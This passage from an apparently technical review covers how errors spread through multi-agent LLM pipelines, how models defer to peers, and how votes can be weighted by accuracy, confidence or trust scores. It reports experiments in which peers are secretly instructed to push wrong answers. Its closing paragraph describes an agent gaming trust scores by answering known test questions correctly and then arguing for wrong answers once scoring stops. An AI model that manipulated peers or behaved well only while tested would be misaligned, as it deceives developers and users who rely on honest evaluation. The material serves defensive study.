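The product runs over the agents whose output agent $i$ reads, and $\beta$ is the chance that a given one of them passes the claim on. The recovery rate $\delta$ corresponds to $c$ in the simpler model, and the expression in square brackets corresponds to $m$, except that it grows as more of the agent's sources adopt the claim.

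In four team structures, the best-fitting $\delta$ was between 0 and 0.025, which means that agents in the fitted model almost never correct an error. But the claim in this test was a random codeword, which the agents had no reason to reject. The fit therefore shows how text gets repeated, and is weak evidence of how often agents would correct a factual mistake.

Xie and colleagues also derive a warning sign for early growth, $\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta$, where $\rho(A)$ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the table of who reads whom. This does not work for a pipeline, because no message in a one-way chain returns to an earlier agent, so $\rho(A)$ is zero and the condition can never hold. Yet in their five-agent chain, the codeword reached 92% of the agents on average. An error can ruin a pipeline's output without multiplying, as long as each agent passes it to the next.

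Moving the correction from the second step to the sixth raised the number of rounds affected by the error from 1.0 to 3.9. This is weak evidence that late corrections are less effective, because the measure counts the rounds before the correction and would rise even if late corrections always worked.

### Predicting a system's response from its agents

A developer who knew how each agent responds to faulty input might predict how the whole pipeline would respond. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) propose a method for this, called REPA, in *From Local Errors to System Failures*. They run a workflow twice, once normally and once with a planted error, and a separate model scores how much each agent's input and output changed. From these scores they estimate how strongly each agent passes on a change, then combine the estimates along the connections between agents.

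For one type of error in a simple chain, the method multiplies together how much each agent shrinks or enlarges a change. If the first agent passes on 80% of a change, the second enlarges it by half and the third passes on 50%, the final output should change by 0.8 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.6 times the original change. The full method tracks four types of error, such as factual mistakes and irrelevance, and accounts for one type turning into another.

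Yu and colleagues tested REPA on six workflows and three Qwen models. Its predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured responses, compared with 0.47 for a regression that ignored the intermediate steps. The predicted sizes improved much less, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 compared with 0.25 to 0.26. On ErrPropBench-10, their benchmark of 1,500 questions in ten settings, the rank correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93.

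Despite the paper's title, REPA predicts how much the content changes, not how likely the system is to fail. The normal run may be wrong, so a large change could be an improvement, while a small change to one important number could make the answer wrong. The method is therefore better suited to finding sensitive points in a workflow than to estimating its accuracy. When Yu and colleagues disabled one agent, REPA identified it 77% of the time, compared with 43% for choosing the agent whose output had changed most.

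In the accuracy tests, a factual error in the input shared by all agents lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, averaged over the six workflows. The same kind of error in a single agent's input lowered it by about 2 to 4 points, presumably because the other agents could still work from the correct information.

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) reports that errors shrink along a chain of agents. The hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the third. The averages for each model match the averages for each position exactly, so GPT-5.3 must always have gone first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third in the main runs. The fall could therefore reflect differences between the models. In a smaller comparison that changed the order, GPT-5.3 had a lower hallucination score when it went last than when it went first, so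 reading earlier drafts may have helped somewhat. But factual accuracy in the main three-agent runs also fell, from 78.9% to 76.9%, so the lower hallucination score is not clearly an improvement.

### Structure matters when it preserves evidence

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent faulty in each of six systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Average performance fell by 23.7% in linear systems, 10.5% in flat ones, where agents talk to each other freely, and 5.5% in hierarchical ones. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend hierarchies.

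*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) found a very different ranking when faults affected the messages between agents. Flat systems completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% for sequential and 3.2% for hierarchical systems.

The two results are compatible if a second route for the evidence protects a system, provided that route does not carry the same faulty information. In Huang and colleagues' hierarchical systems, the top agent saw several answers to the same subtask, so it could compare the faulty answer with a sound one. In the later study, the flat system had an extra branch that took the worker's evidence directly to a later agent, while the hierarchy sent everything along the faulty route.

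The extra branch also did little to prevent silent failures, which nobody notices. It mainly prevented failures that the system could already detect. In a matched set of runs, 32.1% of flat runs failed and 51.6% of those failures were silent, so about 17% of flat runs failed silently. In sequential systems, 94.6% of runs failed but only 18.6% of those failures were silent, or about 17–18% of sequential runs.

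Some errors can be detected from the finished work alone. Huang and colleagues tested a pipeline with an analyst, a coder and a tester, in which the system ran the code through a compiler. Planted syntax errors barely affected the results, while errors of meaning did much more damage. A compiler can check syntax as well at the end of a chain as at the start, because the final code contains everything the check requires.

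### What the error amplification figures measure

Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams of independent agents and 4.4-fold in teams with a central coordinator. These figures are estimates, based on token use, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. The teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

A 17-fold increase in failures would be impossible on many tasks. On a planning task set in Minecraft, a single agent failed 43% of the time, so no team could fail more than 2.3 times as often. Teams of independent agents failed 83% of the time, or 1.9 times as often. On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator failed 37% of the time, compared with 65% for a single agent.

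*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves that if $n$ agents each handle an independent part of a job, and any uncaught error spoils the result, the team fails at most $n$ times as often as one agent. For example, if four agents each make an error 10% of the time, the result is faulty in 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, of cases. If a coordinator catches half of the errors, the rate falls to 19%.

The planning results are also weak evidence about how errors travel between agents. Every multi-agent structure solved 39% to 70% fewer tasks than a single agent, but the records suggest that the teams wasted effort. To craft one item, a coordinated team assigned work to three agents, and only one had a necessary task. Of the other two, one was assigned to look up the recipe and one to check an inventory that everyone could see.

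### Where scepticism is worth most

Suppose a pipeline has three handoffs and starts with 30% of its items wrong. All three reviewers are deferential, with the same $c$ and $m$ as before, and a developer can replace one of them with a sceptical reviewer. The table compares a pipeline that keeps its evidence with one that loses it. In the pipeline that loses evidence, the sceptical reviewer's chance of correcting an error falls from 0.30 at the first handoff to 0.20 at the second and 0.05 at the third.

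| Position of the sceptical reviewer | Final error rate, evidence kept | Final error rate, evidence lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 27.7% |
| First handoff | 23.6% | 23.6% |
| Second handoff | 23.5% | 26.3% |
| Third handoff | 23.5% | 30.6% |

If the evidence stays available along the pipeline, the sceptical reviewer's position hardly matters. Last is slightly better, because the reviewer can then also correct errors that the other agents introduced. If the evidence is lost along the way, the first handoff is clearly the best place, and a sceptical reviewer at the end does more harm than good. It corrects no more errors than a deferential reviewer would, but it makes five times as many correct items wrong.

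Errors near the start of a pipeline can also do more damage than later ones. Huang and colleagues found that one coding system solved 22.0% of problems when the agent that set the task was faulty and 26.8% when the agent that wrote the code was faulty. For a second system, the figures were 25.3% and 29.3%. These differences are small for a test of 164 problems, but both systems did worse when the task-setting agent was faulty.

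A developer can also restore evidence further down the chain. Yu and colleagues gave retrieved documents to a single agent chosen by REPA, and accuracy rose by an average of 19 points over no retrieval. With all three models, this worked better than giving the documents only to the agents at the start. This test had no planted errors, so the documents may have helped the agents answer the question rather than catch mistakes.

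Whether the sceptical reviewer at the first handoff does more good than harm depends on how many incoming items are already correct. If 30 of 100 items are wrong, the reviewer corrects nine and introduces errors into three or four others. If only five are wrong, it corrects one or two and introduces errors into nearly five.

Huang and colleagues' results give a rough idea of this trade-off. They told every agent in the pipeline with the analyst, coder and tester to challenge the others' work. With a faulty coder, the share of problems solved rose from 43.3% to 70.7%. Without a faulty coder, it fell from 76.2% to 74.6%, a difference of only two or three problems. At face value, the instruction increases the share of problems solved overall if the coder is faulty in more than about 6% of runs. However, Huang and colleagues deliberately made the coder unreliable, and the threshold would be higher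 for ordinary mistakes that do less damage or are harder to spot.

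## Deferring to the more reliable peer

Instructions to hold firm make an agent less willing to follow any peer, whether that peer is usually right or wrong. A group could do better if each agent deferred only to peers more reliable than itself. If a developer knows how accurate each agent is and the agents' errors are independent, an exact rule gives the weight each vote should have.

### Weighting votes by accuracy

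The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published the rule in 1982. For a yes/no question with no reason to favour either answer in advance, the vote of an agent with solo accuracy $p$ should have a weight of

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and the group should choose the answer with the larger total. The fraction is the odds that the agent is right. Independent pieces of evidence combine by multiplying their odds, which is the same as adding the logarithms. An agent that is right half the time gets no weight, and one that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so its vote counts for the opposite answer. The rule does for votes what inverse-variance weights do for averages.

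Suppose three agents have solo accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. An equal vote is right with probability 0.792, which is worse than the best agent alone. Under the rule, the best agent has a weight of 2.20 and the others have 0.41 each, so the other two cannot outvote it. The best agent should keep its answer, and the others should adopt it.

Adding weak agents hardly changes this. An equal vote with six weak agents instead of two is right with probability 0.793. The group should overrule the strong agent only when all six disagree with it, which raises group accuracy only from 0.9 to 0.901.

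However, the best agent should sometimes defer to weaker ones. If the accuracies are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, two weaker agents that agree have combined odds of 5.4 to 1 in favour of their answer, compared with 4 to 1 for the best agent's. A majority vote is then right with probability 0.826. But if the two weaker agents are copies that always give the same answer, the second adds no evidence, so their odds are only 2.3 to 1 and the best agent should keep its own answer.

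The group also has to know which agent is best. In the first example, adopting a single agent's answer beats an equal vote only if the group picks the strong agent more than 64% of the time. Picking at random would select it 33% of the time.

### Labels that change whom models follow

In their tests with seven scripted peers, Soffer and colleagues also varied whether the wrong peers belonged to the model's own group or to another one. They used three divisions: meaningless groups (Group Blue and Group Green), AI assistants versus humans, and the model's own family versus GPT models. With no group labels, the models gave up 13.3% of their right answers.

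| Division | Wrong peers from the model's own group | Wrong peers from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue or Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Own family or GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |

Two of these figures, 11.8% for human peers and 16.4% for peers of the same family, are too close to 13.3% to rule out chance. The colours had the largest effect, even though they contained no information about accuracy.

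A right answer from an outsider could make models more likely to give up their own right answers. Models gave up 21.4% of their right answers when six peers from their own group were wrong and one peer from the other group was right, compared with 16.7% when all seven peers were wrong and from their own group. In a system that mixes models from several developers, a peer's label could therefore make its correction counterproductive.

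Models also deferred more to peers labelled trustworthy, even without proof. They gave up 19.6% of their correct answers to wrong peers labelled "safety-aligned" and 6.2% to wrong peers labelled as lacking that status. This deference would be useful if such labels tracked accuracy, but a label is one sentence that anyone who can write to the prompt can add.

The majority was always wrong, so the tests measured Resistance but not Receptivity, and the lower rates for outsiders do not show better judgement either. A model that discounts outsiders would probably also reject more of their corrections. When models explained their reasoning first, most of the group differences became too small to distinguish from chance, with rates of 8.1% for the model's own group and 5.6% for the other.

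### Expertise, length and style

Agents can also infer reliability from how a peer writes. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, studied a "representative" agent that reads five peers' answers and reasons, then makes the final decision, as a hub does. Some peers had secret instructions to argue for a particular wrong answer. No message named the model that wrote it, so the representative could judge a peer's expertise only from the text.

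The table shows the representative's accuracy on MMLU-Pro when three of the five peers argued for the wrong answer.

| Representative | Alone | Wrong peers run on Qwen2.5 7B | On Qwen2.5 14B | On GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.1% | 29.9% | 22.6% | 25.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 46.4% | 37.4% | 31.3% | 35.1% |

The larger Qwen model reduced both representatives' accuracy more than the smaller one did. In an honest group, a larger model's greater influence would often help, because larger models tend to be more accurate. But more accurate models were not always more influential. GPT-4o alone answered about 56% of these questions correctly, ten points more than Qwen2.5 14B, yet its wrong arguments reduced the representatives' accuracy less.

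Ko and colleagues suggest that models find arguments from their own family more persuasive because the style is familiar. A Gemma 3 12B representative also did worse when its wrong peers ran on the same model (23.1%) than when they ran on GPT-4o (27.9%), although the smaller Gemma 3 4B showed no such difference. If this pattern is general, agents are most easily swayed by the peers whose agreement is the weakest evidence, because related models are more likely to share errors.

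Longer arguments were sometimes more persuasive too. Ko and colleagues had one wrong peer expand its reason from one sentence to three paragraphs while the other four peers still wrote one sentence each. They used BBQ, a test of social bias in which only some passages state the answer. When the passage stated the answer, the accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B fell from 81.4% to 71.9% on questions about gender and from 91.4% to 81.2% on questions about race.

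Length had a much smaller effect elsewhere. The same model lost less than two points in every subject group of MMLU-Pro and at most 2.5 points on choosing software tools. Ko and colleagues' figures suggest that a verbose peer is less disruptive than a larger group of wrong peers, although they conclude that it can be as disruptive. On the BBQ questions where length mattered most, adding a second wrong peer with a one-sentence reason lowered the score by 16 to 18 points.

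Ko and colleagues told three wrong peers to present themselves as credible experts, to argue in a logical style or to appeal to emotion. These styles lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B by up to seven points on BBQ passages that left the answer open, but had no effect on passages that stated the answer. On MMLU-Pro, claims of expertise and a logical style lowered accuracy the most. None of the three styles misled Qwen2.5 7B more than plain arguments did, and they sometimes misled it less.

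The instructions partly explain the size of all these losses. The representative's prompt told it to answer "based on the responses generated by other agents", which is close to telling it to defer. A reasoning model also lost accuracy under these instructions. With five wrong peers running on GPT-4o, OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 94% to 58% on gender questions whose passages stated the answer.

### Weighting answers by confidence

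An agent's confidence could be a better guide, because it can vary from one question to the next. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* changes the tally model of debate so that each answer adds its author's confidence instead of one count. If an agent's tally has a total of $A$ and its belief in the right answer is $p$, its new belief is

$$p' = \frac{pA + C_R}{A + C_R + C_W}$$

where $C_R$ and $C_W$ are the total confidence behind the right and wrong answers it reads. For identical agents, the paper proves that expected belief rises if right answers tend to come with more confidence than wrong ones.

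Suppose five agents each have a belief of 0.6 and a tally of 5. If they report a confidence of 0.8 when right and 0.5 when wrong, one round raises their expected belief to 0.64. If they always report 0.8, it stays at 0.6, as in an ordinary debate. If they report 0.5 when right and 0.8 when wrong, it falls to 0.56. Overconfidence therefore does no harm as long as agents are still more confident when they are right.

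A group can give its most reliable agent too little weight even when every agent reports its accuracy correctly. Suppose the group with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 uses those numbers directly as voting weights. The two weaker agents have a combined weight of 1.2, so they outvote the best agent whenever they both disagree with it, and group accuracy is still 0.792. Converting the same numbers to log-odds raises it to 0.9.

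Without training, small models' stated confidence is a weak signal of whether their answers are right. One measure is the chance that a model reports more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is no better than guessing. On a set of hard questions, this was 58% for Qwen2.5 7B and 64% for Llama 3.1 8B. Reinforcement learning that rewarded high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones raised both to about 76%. Asking a model the same question repeatedly and counting how often it gave the same answer worked better, at about 85%.

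The researchers then trained the models to use each other's confidence scores in debate. At first the agents learned to ignore their peers and just state an answer, so the researchers rewarded phrases such as "I agree" and "skeptical". This reward encourages agents to mention their peers, but not necessarily to judge them well.

Confidence-based debate was more accurate than a vote among untrained agents, by an average of 1.3 points for Qwen and 2.5 points for Llama over six benchmarks. Some of the largest gains came on two science tests that were not part of the training, including 6.2 points for Llama on GPQA. The training also rewarded correct answers, so these gains cannot all be attributed to confidence. In a fairer comparison, both versions started from a deliberately varied set of first answers and trained the agents to combine answers, but only one used confidence. That version scored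 2.0 points higher for Qwen and 0.9 points higher for Llama. The main results do not include a vote weighted by confidence, which might have produced much of the gain without a debate.

Confidence can also determine when an agent asks for help. In Yoa and colleagues' system, a leader answers first and consults a peer only if it is unsure. The system measures confidence from the probabilities the leader gave to the words of its answer, rather than from its stated confidence. The system used about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single agent.

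Yoa and colleagues prove that the leader gains at least $P(U)\,\rho\,\delta$ in accuracy, where $P(U)$ is how often the leader is unsure, $\rho$ is the chance that a consulted peer then offers a right answer, and $\delta$ is how much that answer raises the leader's chance of being right. If these are 30%, 50% and 20 points, the gain is at least three points. The proof assumes that consulting peers who are all wrong does no harm on average, but tests with scripted peers show that wrong peers often do harm. A leader that is confidently wrong never consults its peers, so this method does little to correct a misconception that training has firmly ingrained in the model.

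### Training agents to judge arguments

Agents could also learn to assess the reasoning itself, whoever wrote it. *Learning from Self-Debate* describes a way to train this skill. A model attempts a mathematics problem several times. The training program then shows it two of these attempts in random order, one with the most common answer and one with the second most common, and the model writes a new solution. The program rewards right final answers and penalizes wrong ones, in both the first attempts and the new solution.

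The paper represents the skill by adding an agent's own criticism to its tally. Let $m$ be the number of counts that the criticism adds, $g$ the expected number of those that go to the right answer, and $n$ the number of answers the agent reads. If every answer still adds one count, the expected belief rises by

$$\frac{g - m\,p}{A+m+n}$$

For example, an agent with a belief of 0.6 and a tally of 5 might read five answers and then add two counts from its own criticism, with 80% of those two counts going to the right answer on average. Its expected belief rises by 0.4/12, or 3.3 percentage points. If the criticism continues to favour the right answer by 20 points more than the agent's belief does, the next round adds 2.1 points and the one after that 1.5, because the tally keeps growing. If the criticism favours the right answer no more than the agent's belief already does, it does not raise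 the expected belief.

The researchers compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same kind of problems. Five copies of a model answered questions from four mathematics tests, then debated for one round.

| Model and training | Vote on first answers | After debate | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary | 32.8% | 33.6% | +0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, self-debate | 34.1% | 35.8% | +1.7 |
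| Qwen3-4B-Base, ordinary | 52.8% | 52.9% | +0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, self-debate | 54.2% | 57.7% | +3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, ordinary | 54.2% | 53.6% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, self-debate | 56.7% | 61.6% | +4.9 |

For the largest model, the training turned a small average loss from debate into an average gain of almost five points across four tests. But these averages give each test equal weight. Debate added only 0.2 points on the largest test, which has 500 problems, and 4.6 to 8.0 points on the other three, which have 30 or 40 problems each. If every problem is weighted equally, the gain from debate is about 1.3 points, compared with a loss of 1.2 points after ordinary training.

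Training also made the models better at solving problems alone, which is a reason to compare debate with a vote over more answers. With 32 answers per problem (four on the largest test), voting gave the trained Qwen3-8B-Base an average of 65.0%, compared with 61.6% after debate. The vote used about three times as many responses as the debate on the small tests but fewer than half as many on the largest, where the two methods scored about the same.

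Shared errors limit this approach. The model practises choosing between its own conflicting answers, but the training program discards every problem that the model gets wrong on all its attempts, because identical rewards give it nothing to learn from. Five copies that share a misconception are likely to make the same mistake in their first answers and to overlook it in each other's arguments.

The agents' answers also become more alike as a debate continues. This, together with the shrinking benefit of each round's criticism, can explain why accuracy on most of the tests rose in the early rounds and then declined. The evidence covers only mathematics, where a program can mark the answers and an agent can often check a step for itself.

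### Scoring agents on known questions

A record of past accuracy is harder to fake than confidence or a persuasive style. A developer can test the agents on questions with known answers and give the more accurate ones more influence. Abedini and colleagues propose a defence that uses trust scores to reduce suspect agents' influence as a discussion continues. They report that wrong agents succeeded much less often in taking over the discussion and that cooperation was preserved, even when the attacker adapted to the defence.

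When agents differ greatly in accuracy, a few questions are usually enough to identify the best one. With accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the best agent gets the top score 77% of the time after five questions and 90% after ten, if the developer breaks ties at random. Adopting the top scorer's answers then gives an accuracy of 0.83 after five questions and 0.87 after ten, compared with 0.792 for an equal vote. Small differences take far more questions to detect. For agents with accuracies of 0.75 and 0.70, the standard error of the measured difference is as large as the difference itself even after 160 questions, although choosing the wrong agent lowers accuracy by only five percentage points.

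How much a lower trust score helps depends on the network. Suppose one of six agents is fully stubborn and wrong, and the others have an effective peer pull of 0.9. In a complete network, the others must give the wrong agent less than 7.4% of their attention to keep it from supplying more than half of the group's average opinion. In a star network where the wrong agent is a leaf, the hub must give it less than 15%. If the wrong agent is the hub, the leaves have no other peers to shift their attention to. They can only become less receptive to peers in general, or the developer can replace the hub.

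Higher trust can also help a reliable agent correct the group. In the earlier example of a leaf that is certain of the right answer, the other leaves settled at 0.48, and the group voted for the wrong answer. If the hub raises the weight it gives that leaf from 0.2 to 0.4, the hub settles at 0.58 and the other leaves at 0.51, so the whole group is right.

Trust scores are reliable only if the questions used to test the agents resemble the real ones. An agent that does well on arithmetic may do badly on medicine, so a developer who tests only arithmetic could give it too much influence on medical questions. Accuracy scores also don't measure whether agents make mistakes independently. Three copies of a good model would each earn a high score, and their shared mistakes would then count three times. A developer can use the same test results to find agents that make the same errors and reduce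 their combined weight.

An agent can also game frozen scores by correctly answering the questions with known answers and then arguing for wrong answers once the scoring stops. Mixing such questions into ordinary work at unpredictable times would make this harder, but it requires a steady supply of questions that the agents cannot recognise as tests.
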